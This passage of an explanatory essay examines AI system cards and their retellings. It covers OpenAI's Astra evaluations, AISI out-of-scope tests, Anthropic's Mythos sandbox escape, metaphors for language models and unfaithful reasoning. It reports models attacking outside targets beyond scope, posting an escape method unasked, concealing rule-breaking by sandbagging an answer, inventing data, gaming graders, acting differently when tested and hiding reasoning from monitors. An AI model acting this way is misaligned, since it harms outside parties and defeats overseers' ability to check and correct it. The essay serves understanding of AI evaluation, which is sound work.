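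OpenAI replied that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and that customers got it with stricter safeguards, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported. This is a fair objection to the claim that customers can now do what AISI's testers did, but it also means that the test didn't measure how well the stricter safeguards work.

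### Prompts chosen because they are hard

OpenAI chose hard conversations for its main content tests, so it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning what users typically send. Its test for factual errors likewise uses conversations in which users had complained of such errors. A model that fails one in ten of these prompts will presumably fail a much smaller share of ordinary ones, so a customer can't use the results to estimate how many mistakes to expect in a week.

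Choosing prompts this way can also favour a new model over an old one. Suppose two models are equally good, and each fails a random 100 of 1,000 prompts. A tester who keeps only the 100 prompts that the old model failed will score the old model at 0% and the new one at about 90%.

Astra's lead in resisting jailbreaks is probably due partly to how the test prompts were made. Astra refused 97.3% of one set of high-risk biology prompts and Sol only 5.8%, but OpenAI's attacking programs had designed those prompts to get past earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra. This is some evidence that Astra hadn't just learned to resist one attacker's methods, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models. A second test is fairer because its attackers adapt to each model's answers, and Astra beat the earlier models there too.

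The replay of 54,218 coding tasks avoids this problem by starting from real work. While Astra and Sol each produced the next turn, another language model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. To check how realistic this was, OpenAI showed Sol the real version of a task beside the one with Astra's simulated turn and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulation 42.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart, so the simulation was good but not perfect.

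Staff at an AI company don't use a model as a hospital or a school would, and a single turn may be too short to reveal trouble that builds up over a long task. OpenAI treats the results as an additional signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety outside it. The results are still more informative than the tests on hard prompts. Serious flags fell from 73 to 34, and minor flags fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. But Astra got more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and keys, which the totals don't show.

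### Behaviour that no test covers

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that the update had done well in its usual tests and that users in a limited trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy, and released the update anyway. A system card could have listed the test results accurately without revealing the problem.

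Developers can look for such failures after release. In one project, OpenAI used language models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and then examine what the chatbot had done. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's rules for its models, and users seemed not to notice some of the breaches. Unlike a fixed test, this method doesn't require anyone to guess the failure in advance. But it needs conversations with users, so its findings about a new model come too late for the card published at launch. It might also have missed much of GPT-4o's flattery, since flattery tends to improve people's mood.

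### When the model notices the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is probably testing it, just as a restaurant may take more care over a customer who looks like an inspector. This evaluation awareness could affect any behavioural result in a system card.

OpenAI looks for evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning. In the replayed coding tasks, it found signs of this in 9.6% of Astra's attempts and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Apollo Research found signs in 41.1% of Astra's runs and 27.7% of those of an older model, GPT-5.5, when both used the same reasoning-length setting. At the longest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of these rates and the short testing period, Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence.

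OpenAI checked whether awareness could explain Astra's better record on the coding tasks. Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model wrote down a suspicion, compared with 53% fewer over all tasks, so written suspicions don't account for the improvement. The check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

The more tests a model recognises, the more the card understates its misbehaviour. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and misbehaves in 2% of cases otherwise. If it recognises half of the tests, the card will report a rate of 1%, and the rate in use will be twice as high. If it recognises 99 tests out of 100, the card will report 0.02%, and the rate in use will be a hundred times as high. Apollo's figures would put Astra near the milder case if the model always wrote down its suspicions that it was being tested,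 but it may not.

Awareness of being tested doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In the test with the planted shortcut, Sol's reasoning sometimes discussed how the testers had planted it, yet Sol attacked the shortcut in more than half of the runs reported in the card. OpenAI uses "oversight gaming" for the narrower case in which a model acts on reasoning about its grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the result. The company suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its grading much like tests whose questions were in the model's training data.

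A model might behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing there is real. AISI raised this possibility about its own simulations of Astra. If Astra attacks outside targets only after correctly working out that they are simulated, the attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But a model's belief that it is in a simulation does little to protect others, because the belief can be wrong. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went out of bounds.

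### What a clean record would prove

The real simulation found failures, but even if Astra had completed 54,000 of the replayed tasks without a serious flag, much about its behaviour would still be uncertain.

If the model misbehaves with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

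(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 54,000 tasks, the bound is 3/54,000, or 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a model would fail about 560 times in 10 million tasks.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 33 | about 300,000 |
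| 20,000 | about 1 in 6,700 | about 1,500 |
| 54,000 | 1 in 18,000 | about 560 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

In the real simulation, Astra received 34 serious flags, which is 0.063% of tasks, or about 6,300 in every 10 million. Even if every flag was correct, sampling error means the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 4,300 to 8,800. The bound for a clean record does apply to OpenAI's highest severity level, reserved for misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan, because neither model received such a flag. The true rate could still be as high as one in every 18,000 tasks.

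The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but test cases often resemble one another. If 54,000 tasks consisted of 540 groups of 100 near-copies, and the model always did the same thing within a group, the tester would have only 540 independent trials. The bound would then be 1 in 180, a hundred times weaker.

Apollo's results show that a large sample can cover a narrow range of conditions. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 more runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the formula, its failure rate in those conditions is probably below 1 in 6,700. But this bound applies to hardly anything else, because all 20,000 runs used one kind of task and included a warning that few employers would think to give.

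OpenAI made a similar point in the warnings it added to the card on 9 September, writing that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. More trials of the same kind would lower the bound for the setting tested but provide no information about other settings.

### Who marks the results

Nobody at OpenAI could read all 54,218 of Astra's responses closely, so a monitoring program graded them using the model's written reasoning. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, so part of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could come from cases the program missed. To explain the whole fall, the program would have to be less than half as good at catching Astra's cases as Sol's. That seems like a large difference, but a smaller one would still make the improvement look bigger than it was.

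False alarms also matter when real failures are so rare. If the program wrongly flagged one harmless response in 2,000, it would produce about 27 false flags over the whole set, most of Astra's 34. OpenAI reports that the highest severity level had come up only as a false alarm or in artificial tests of the monitor. People can reread 34 flagged responses in an afternoon and discard the mistakes, but failures the program missed are much harder to find because they could be anywhere among the other 54,000.

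### What the developer reports

OpenAI published the Astra card on Thursday 3 September 2026. The next day, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts they had found on a long-dormant German software wiki. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Saturday that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. It promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

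OpenAI released the framework on 16 September with six reports of behaviour it had seen while training or testing models. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) covered the reports that day. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's model used 'jailbreak-like instructions' to ignore constraints* describes an unreleased research model that wrote notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. During its training, Sol instructed itself to invent missing data. Another model, which had worked out an answer by running code, put a file on the public internet without asking the user so that it could cite an online source. A News reports that OpenAI called the six an initial set and not a comprehensive account of known issues.

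OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these cases, which also show why an accurate card may leave out relevant misbehaviour. A card describes a particular model at release, but at least two of the six cases concerned a model that was still in training or that OpenAI had never released. A customer might reasonably want to know about such cases, since OpenAI may use the same methods to build its next model.

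The choice of tests to publish can also mislead. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests on a new model that is only as good as the old one, so chance decides which scores higher on each test. The new model will score higher on about ten. A card that included only those ten would show an improvement in every test, and each result would be genuine. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this with Astra, and the card includes several unfavourable results, but a reader can't rule it out from the card alone. When OpenAI published the six reports, it said that decisions about AI need evidence that people outside the companies can examine.

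### Two tests of staying within bounds

OpenAI and AISI both tested whether Astra would go beyond its authorised scope, and their results seem to conflict. OpenAI designed its test, which includes a planted shortcut, after its agents broke out of a hacking evaluation in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. The launch post cites the result, 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra, as evidence that Astra is OpenAI's most aligned model.

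On 28 September AISI reported that Astra went out of bounds in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports completed attack rates of 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | The hardest problems in a set of hacking exercises | Difficult simulated security exercises |
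| Opportunity to go out of bounds | A shortcut planted in the test's own infrastructure | Simulated internet access that seemed to be on by accident |
| Safeguards against hacking | Off | Off |
| What the rate counts | Attacks on the shortcut | Completed attacks on outside targets |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Both sets of figures can be true because the tests gave Astra different opportunities to misbehave. Attacking the planted shortcut is cheating on the exercise. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions throughout training, although it says it did not build training exercises to match this test. Astra may have learned not to cheat without learning to leave outside targets alone.

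The difference in what the rates count may also matter, because AISI's rate for completed attacks excludes failed attempts on outside targets. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, and Sol is newer than GPT-5.5, so part of the rise from zero to 29.2% may reflect greater skill. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often, whether or not it completed an attack.

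In AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking first is better behaviour, but here it gave Astra a pretext for attacking that the other models did not have.

In the AISI runs that OpenAI included in the card, instructions that ruled out the internet more explicitly cut Astra's rate of attack from 12% to 0.4%. AISI later reported a higher rate, 29.2%, for the same model, presumably because the set-up or the method of counting had changed. Astra has no single rate of going out of bounds that a test could discover, and a customer would learn more from the effect of the instructions than from any of the percentages.

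AISI's result is also hard to dismiss as a product of simulation, because something similar had already happened with live internet access. In July, AISI declared a security incident and reviewed 122 test runs by several models. It found 19 actions beyond the scope of testing, in 10 of the runs. Sol went beyond the scope in one of its 35 runs, or about 3%, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as about 13%.

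The count depended on where the boundary lay. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the models could attack and several systems that they could not, while AISI intended everything outside the simulated networks to be off limits. A model that attacked a system on neither list would have broken the intended rule but arguably not the written one. The grader has to decide which rule applies before anyone can calculate a rate.

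### Results that readers can rely on

The card's comparisons are more reliable than its rates, provided that both models faced the same conditions. On the replayed coding tasks, Astra and Sol had the same inputs, tools and monitor. If the two had been equally likely to get a serious flag, a split as uneven as 34 to 73 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. In OpenAI's later comparison on 50,319 tasks, Sol's rate was 0.131%, close to the earlier 0.135%. This suggests that the measurement is stable, although the two sets of tasks may overlap.

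Another good comparison comes from a test that OpenAI wrote after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on it. In the test, models doing office work met a warning or were refused access. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This is good evidence that Astra looks for ways around such barriers less often than Sol, but its rate in a particular office may not be close to 19%, because the barriers and the stakes there may be quite different.

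A card can also prove that a behaviour is possible, and one clear case is enough, even if it isn't typical. For example, Astra's use of a secret key to read Slack messages shows that it can do this when given an ordinary debugging request. Similarly, in AISI's test on the simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, which a model with a success rate below 78% would do less than 5% of the time. If it had failed all 12, AISI could have concluded only that its success rate in those conditions was probably below 22%, and better tools might have changed the result.

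Error rates are most useful for a tool that does one narrow job. In November 2026 OpenAI released a model card and a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. The classifier doesn't plan or use tools, so OpenAI can test it on images for which it knows the right answer. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases.

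In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain that organisations can use the results to decide how suspicious an image must look before the system flags it, and when a person should review it. The card also revealed a serious weakness in the classifier, whose main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that this gap will carry over to real use only if the test images are realistic. They add that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers publish no cards.

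Even with these error rates, a platform needs an estimate of its own traffic to work out how many alarms will be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier catches 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On a test set in which half the images show abuse, more than 99% of its alarms would be correct. But if a platform's users upload a million images a day and 100 of those images show abuse, the classifier will raise about 1,085 alarms a day, and about 1,000 of them will be false. The platform can use this estimate to hire enough people to review the alarms.

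## What simplified narratives keep and lose

The platform could plan for false alarms because it had error rates, which readers of a simplified narrative seldom have. What those readers can still work out about the model depends on which conditions and numbers the writer left out.

### Five things to cut

Suppose a system card contains this sentence: "With its filters on, the new chatbot refused 97 of 100 requests for help with a burglary; last year's model refused 93, a difference that could be chance." A writer shortening it can cut five things.

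| What the writer cuts | A shorter claim | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The test conditions | "It refused 97 of 100 burglary requests" | It would do the same without filters |
| The comparison | "It now refuses nearly all burglary requests" | The old model often helped burglars |
| The rate | "It refuses more burglary requests than the old model" | The improvement is large |
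| The uncertainty | "It is better at refusing than the old model" | Another test would give the same ranking |
| The difference between "can" and "does" | "It helps burglars" | It usually helps them |

The same result can be reported as "Chatbot refuses to help burglars", which leaves out three of the answers, or as "Chatbot helps burglars", which leaves out the other 97. "Chatbot can help burglars" would be true, because it did so three times, but many readers would take it to mean that the chatbot often does.

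A short claim also leaves out how strong the result behind it was. "It refuses more burglary requests than the old model" is true whether the figures are 97 against 93 or 97 against 5.

### "Our most aligned model"

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI published three accounts of how well aligned GPT-6 Astra is, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what people intend. The launch post calls Astra "our most aligned model" and, in the opening line, the most aligned in the world. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which has about 6,200 characters, makes the more modest claim that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". The system card makes the same comparison and describes the tests behind it. An October copy of the card, which includes appendices that OpenAI added later, has about 248,000 characters.

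The claim about the whole world has the least support. The launch post ends with a table of six alignment results, and only one of them includes another company's models. In that test of computer use, which OpenAI designed, Astra caused unintended harm in 2.4% of cases, and three Claude models did so in 9.5% to 18.3%. The table has no results for Google's Gemini. It also has none for OpenAI's models before Sol, so the claim "our most aligned model" also needs evidence from the system card.

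Calling a model "most aligned" also assumes a single scale. Astra did better than Sol on most of OpenAI's tests, but it searched for passwords and keys more often, and in AISI's simulations it attacked outside targets more often. A customer who worried mainly about attacks on outsiders could reasonably rank Sol above Astra.

| | Launch post | Safety overview | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with the planted shortcut | Rates for both models | No figures | Rates, and how OpenAI chose the tasks |
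| Replayed coding tasks | Not mentioned | About half as many serious flags | Number of flags and of tasks |
| Harder to monitor than Sol | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the tests |
| Evaluation awareness | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Rates in several tests |

The launch post's account of the shortcut test keeps the comparison, the rates and the fact that Sol's safeguards were off. But it leaves out that OpenAI deliberately chose the hardest hacking tasks and that Astra solved only 1.3% of them. The October copy of the card adds that a zero on this test is limited evidence about other tasks. The launch post uses the same zero to support a promise that customers can delegate work "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

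In the safety overview, OpenAI gives the number of coding tasks, more than 54,000, but not the number of flags. Astra had 39 fewer serious flags than Sol, or about one fewer for every 1,400 tasks. "Half as many" doesn't show how small this difference is, because it would also be true of totals of 15,000 and 30,000.

The overview also omits a connection between two of its points. Its third point is that Astra received about half as many flags, and its fifth is that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. The flags came from a program that assessed the models by their written reasoning, so the fifth point weakens the third. The overview doesn't explain where the flags came from, so readers can't see this, and a summary like this can mislead them even when every sentence in it is accurate.

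The launch post says Astra is harder to monitor, which many launch posts would leave out. It bases this on tests that "explicitly asked it to evade monitoring". But the system card also reports a decline on OpenAI's standard tests, and describes one test in which just telling Astra about a monitor could make it write down much less of its reasoning.

The summary at the front of the card has since changed. The October copy has a sentence about "the limitations introduced by evaluation awareness" that is missing from the separate overview published on 3 September. OpenAI probably added it on 9 September, when it expanded the card's warnings about alignment tests. The sentence directs readers to the right section, but those who read only the summary still won't learn that Astra showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in about half of Apollo's runs at the longest reasoning setting.

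### From a 244-page card to a headline

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls the model its best-aligned so far but thinks it probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic explains this apparent conflict by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire her for harder climbs. If a new model acted recklessly half as often per task as the old one, but people gave it three times as many tasks and each failure did four times the damage, the total damage would be six times as high.

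The comparison to a guide makes this easy to grasp, and it applies equally well to a customer who delegates more work to Astra because Astra is better aligned. But it leaves out that, in a few cases, earlier versions of Mythos broke a rule and then tried to hide it, which people don't expect of a good guide.

In the incident that reached the headlines, a simulated user told an earlier version of Mythos to break out of a sandbox, a secured test computer, and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model got onto the open internet and emailed him while he was eating a sandwich in a park. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. The sandbox was separate from the computers that held the model's weights, and the model did not show that it could reach those weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

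The model was following instructions when it escaped, so the escape is evidence of what it can do. No one asked for the posting, so it is evidence of how an early version behaved on its own at least once. News reports that left out the instruction made the escape look like disobedience too.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) is the clearest example. It never mentions that someone told the model to escape and to send a message. The full headline adds "so the company won't release it", but the reason Gizmodo quotes from the system card is a "large increase in capabilities", and Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) focuses on the thousands of software vulnerabilities that Mythos found. The escape did demonstrate a dangerous capability, so the headline has some basis, but it presents a general judgement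 about the model as a reaction to one event.

Other outlets kept more. Futurism's *Anthropic Warns That "Reckless" Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing* and The Insider's Russian report *Новая модель ИИ Anthropic «сбежала» из изолированного компьютера* both mention the instruction and the earlier version.

| Condition in the card | The Next Web | Futurism | The Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
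| A user told the model to escape | No | Yes | Yes |
| It was an earlier version | Only "a version" | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody asked it to post its method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concealment was rare | Not covered | Yes, without a figure | Yes, under 0.001% of interactions |
| It did not show access to its weights | No | No | No |

Without the condition about the weights, readers of Futurism's report could easily think that Mythos had copied itself onto the internet. Futurism compares the incident with an older test in which a version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive, and adds that Mythos, unlike ChatGPT, managed to get onto the internet. Futurism also quotes Anthropic's definition of "reckless" as ignoring obvious or stated safety limits, but omits the next sentence, where Anthropic says the word generally isn't meant to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning.

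Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* opens with a surprising email, then explains a few sentences later that researchers had asked an early snapshot of the model to break out. This order keeps the drama and misleads only readers who stop before the explanation.

Lack of space doesn't explain the worst omissions. The Next Web's headline has 17 words, the same number as this alternative: "Told to escape a test computer, an early Anthropic model did, then posted its method online unasked." In its separate risk update, Anthropic needs only one sentence to say that the concealment was rare and involved "previous versions".

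Retellings can keep a vivid detail but lose the facts around it. gentic.news, in an article labelled as AI-generated, reported that the model used its internet access to "autonomously email a researcher", although the user had asked for a message. In Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos*, somebody asks Mythos for help planning an event and it emails a park's administration office to reserve space. The card mentions the park and the email but not the event. The same page describes the instructed escape correctly as a separate incident.

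A summary can report the conditions of a test and still conclude too much from the result. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) condenses 303 pages into 21 minutes and mentions that the model was told to escape. But it uses the escape to support a prediction that Mythos could probably break out of "whatever software box we try to put it in". One successful escape doesn't show that every sandbox would fail, and a result in the system card counts against the prediction. When an outside tester put an early snapshot in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software, the snapshot found no new way out. That result shows only the minimum the model could do, because it was still improving as testers let it work for longer.

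The incident was not just hype, though. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

### Three metaphors for a language model

A launch claim concerns one model, but a metaphor can shape what a person expects of every chatbot. The most common metaphor is that a chatbot "just predicts the next word", which is almost literally true of the first stage of training. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan recommended keeping this description in mind. He argued that someone who asks a language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to follow that question in human-written text.

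The simplified account that a language model predicts words leads to some correct predictions. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 messages in a simple cipher. It decoded 51% of them correctly when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same for both. A person who knew only that GPT-4 predicts words might have guessed that it would do better on the likely messages. The same group later found a weaker version of the pattern in o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason.

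The metaphor of predicting "the next word" misleads people if they take it to mean that the model never looks further ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote a rhyming couplet. Features for the rhyme "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and suppressing them made it end the line with a different word. The metaphor also leaves out reinforcement learning. After this training, a model still produces one token at a time, but it no longer simply imitates the most likely continuation of human text.

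Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the term "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) for a system that stitches together pieces of language it has seen, according to how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning. From this image, readers can correctly expect prejudices copied from the training text and fluent answers with no understanding of the person asking. They can also learn that they may be supplying the meaning themselves.

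People who expect a language model to repeat old phrases like a parrot will misjudge what it can do in mathematics. Mathematicians have long tried to show that pairs of prime numbers keep occurring within a fixed distance of each other, however far one counts. For over a decade the smallest distance anyone had proved was 246, until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186, and has published the proof. The training text contained no such proof to repeat. This doesn't refute Bender and colleagues' claim about meaning, since they could reply that a system can combine symbols in new and correct ways without understanding them. But if so, their claim does little to help people predict which problems a model can solve.

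Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed a third metaphor in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They suggest treating a chatbot as if it were playing a character, or more exactly, as if it held many possible characters at once and narrowed them down as the conversation continued. In their example, a chatbot agrees to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. Unlike a person, it may not have chosen one at the start, so if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies.

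Role-play explains why a chatbot may plead for its life when a user threatens to switch it off, as characters in stories do, and why changing its instructions can produce what looks like a different personality. Results from the Jacobian lens complicate the twenty-questions example, because the Claude model asked to think of a sport had apparently settled on soccer before it answered.

A system with access to email or bank accounts can do real harm while playing a part, as Shanahan and colleagues warned, so it is dangerous to read "role-play" as only pretending. The early version of Mythos may have been acting like a hacker in a film when it posted its method on real websites. The word also suggests an actor with views of its own behind the character, and Shanahan and colleagues don't think there is one.

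Each of the three metaphors is better for correcting a particular mistake than for describing a model generally. "Parrot" helps someone who trusts fluent answers too much, but it could lead someone who already thinks chatbots are useless to underestimate Astra's ability to break into a computer.

### When a language model writes the explanation

Language models now write many simplified narratives, including explanations of other models. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model to turn SHAP scores into a short paragraph and another to grade the paragraph for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The paragraphs scored well when the first model had a few good examples to copy. But the second model checks accuracy only against the SHAP scores, not against the model being explained.

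The language model that writes the narrative can also add reasons that weren't in the original explanation. Suppose SHAP attributes most of the 23-year-old applicant's rejection to her age. "Your age lowered your score" is a fair translation. "Your age lowered your score because younger people have less stable incomes" is more satisfying, but neither SHAP nor the lender's model contains that reason. The language model has supplied it from general knowledge, and the applicant can't tell that it was added.

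Language models also tend to remove the limits on scientific results. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes:

- a result about some of the people studied becomes a result about people in general;
- a past-tense finding ("the treatment was effective") becomes a present-tense one ("the treatment is effective");
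- a description becomes a recommendation.

The summaries by DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B made broader claims than the original in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse, possibly because broad claims sound more confident and the models may have associated confidence with accuracy.

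The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old, so these percentages may not hold for current ones. But newer models in their sample tended to generalise more than older ones, so the problem may persist. Readers can quickly check a summary for overgeneralisation by comparing the tense and subject of its main sentence with those in the original. For example, the 0.001% rate in the Mythos card applies to "earlier versions" of the model and to use by Anthropic's own staff. A summary that said "Mythos hides its mistakes in under 0.001% of cases" would misstate both the model and the users.

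### Models describing themselves

A chatbot can also explain its own answers, but its explanation may be false even when the answer is right. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, rather than the two paths in its attribution graph. The model had learned both how to add and how people explain addition, but nothing in its training made its explanation match its method.

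Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can omit what influenced that answer, even though the model can use the reasoning to reach it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had evidently influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The reasoning often gave other plausible grounds for the answer.

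Measurements from 2026 suggest that newer models still leave a lot out of their written reasoning. Anthropic compared Mythos's written reasoning with the model's internal activity. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, it found evidence that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. In a small number of training episodes, the activity suggested that Mythos was reasoning about how a grader would score it, and once about how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. None of this reasoning appeared in the written text.

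The 29% comes from a new method that Anthropic had not used on earlier models, so it doesn't show whether the problem is growing. It also depends on whether researchers interpreted the activity correctly. Anthropic still considers Mythos's written reasoning generally readable and a good guide to what the model will do. Both findings can be true, because text that predicts most actions can still omit the awkward reasons for a few.

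OpenAI's results for Astra point to a decline. OpenAI reports that Astra leaves more incriminating information out of its reasoning than earlier models did, and can do much more without writing any reasoning down. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. The absence of written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model did nothing wrong.

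An admission in the model's reasoning is stronger evidence. In one of the concealment cases, an earlier version of Mythos used a forbidden method to get the exact answer to an estimation problem, then wrote in its reasoning that its final answer must not be too accurate. An inspector who read that would need no further proof of what the model was doing. She is most likely to find such a passage in a hard task. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a hard task inside unrelated text, so it still has to write down much of what it is working out on such tasks.

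## When a simplification is honest

The official London Underground map straightens the lines and alters the distances between stations, but passengers don't regard it as a lie because it correctly shows which lines meet where. A short account of a model can also be partly false without misleading anyone, but some false accounts leave readers worse off than no account.

### False statements that help people understand

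The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls helpful inaccuracies "felicitous falsehoods". *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) applies her idea to AI. On Elgin's view, a representation can be "true enough" for a purpose if it is approximately true, is false only in irrelevant respects, or fails only in cases nobody cares about. The Underground map is true enough for a passenger changing trains, but not for one deciding whether to walk to the next station.

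The usual example from science is the ideal gas law,

*PV* = *nRT*,

which relates a gas's pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* to the amount of gas *n*, with *R* a constant. The law treats the molecules as if they never interacted, which is false. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, explains why this does so little harm. Physicists can add terms for the interactions:

*PV* = *nRT* (1 + *B*(*n*/*V*) + *C*(*n*/*V*)² + …),

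where *B* and *C* depend on the temperature. In a hot gas at low pressure the extra terms almost vanish, so leaving them out shows a physicist that the interactions make no real difference there. At high pressure they do matter, and physicists use another equation.

Some philosophers reply that the false assumption only makes the law convenient, and that people's understanding comes from the true parts. Both views lead to much the same advice for someone writing an explanation, which is to keep falsehoods out of anything the reader needs to get right.

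Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a model that the Dutch health institute, RIVM, built in 2021 to measure nitrogen pollution. To reduce the computation, RIVM treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. It later removed this shortcut because the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The shortcut might have had very little effect on an estimate of the pollution right beside a motorway, but it distorted any comparison between polluters.

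### Surrogates as idealisations

Critics of surrogates such as LIME's say that they merely rationalise a model's decisions, as a person may invent a respectable reason for something she has already done. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out the objection in three steps:

1. The surrogate computes a different function from the model.
2. It sometimes gives a different output.
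3. Something with both of these faults probably doesn't give people much understanding of the model.

Fleisher accepts the first two steps and rejects the third, because the ideal gas law has both faults and still helps people understand gases.

To tell an idealisation from a mistake, he looks for three signs in a model that also predicts well. An idealisation makes the account simpler, flags what doesn't matter (often by giving it an obviously impossible value), and sets aside some real causes so that people can see the one they are interested in. For example, biologists who study why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours use a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are obviously false of bats, but the model shows how sharing food can be beneficial in the long run.

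Fleisher finds all three signs in LIME. To explain why a program labelled a photograph "cat", LIME can grey out everything except the cat's face, showing that the rest made no important difference. But flagging works only if the reader knows that the account isn't literally true. A physicist knows that molecules interact, but a borrower who reads that her address counted for nothing has no reason to doubt it, even if the model gave it a small weight. Still, the argument shows that an explanation can be false in places and worth having. Fleisher accepts that successful uses of these methods may be rare so far, partly because LIME and SHAP can identify different features as important.

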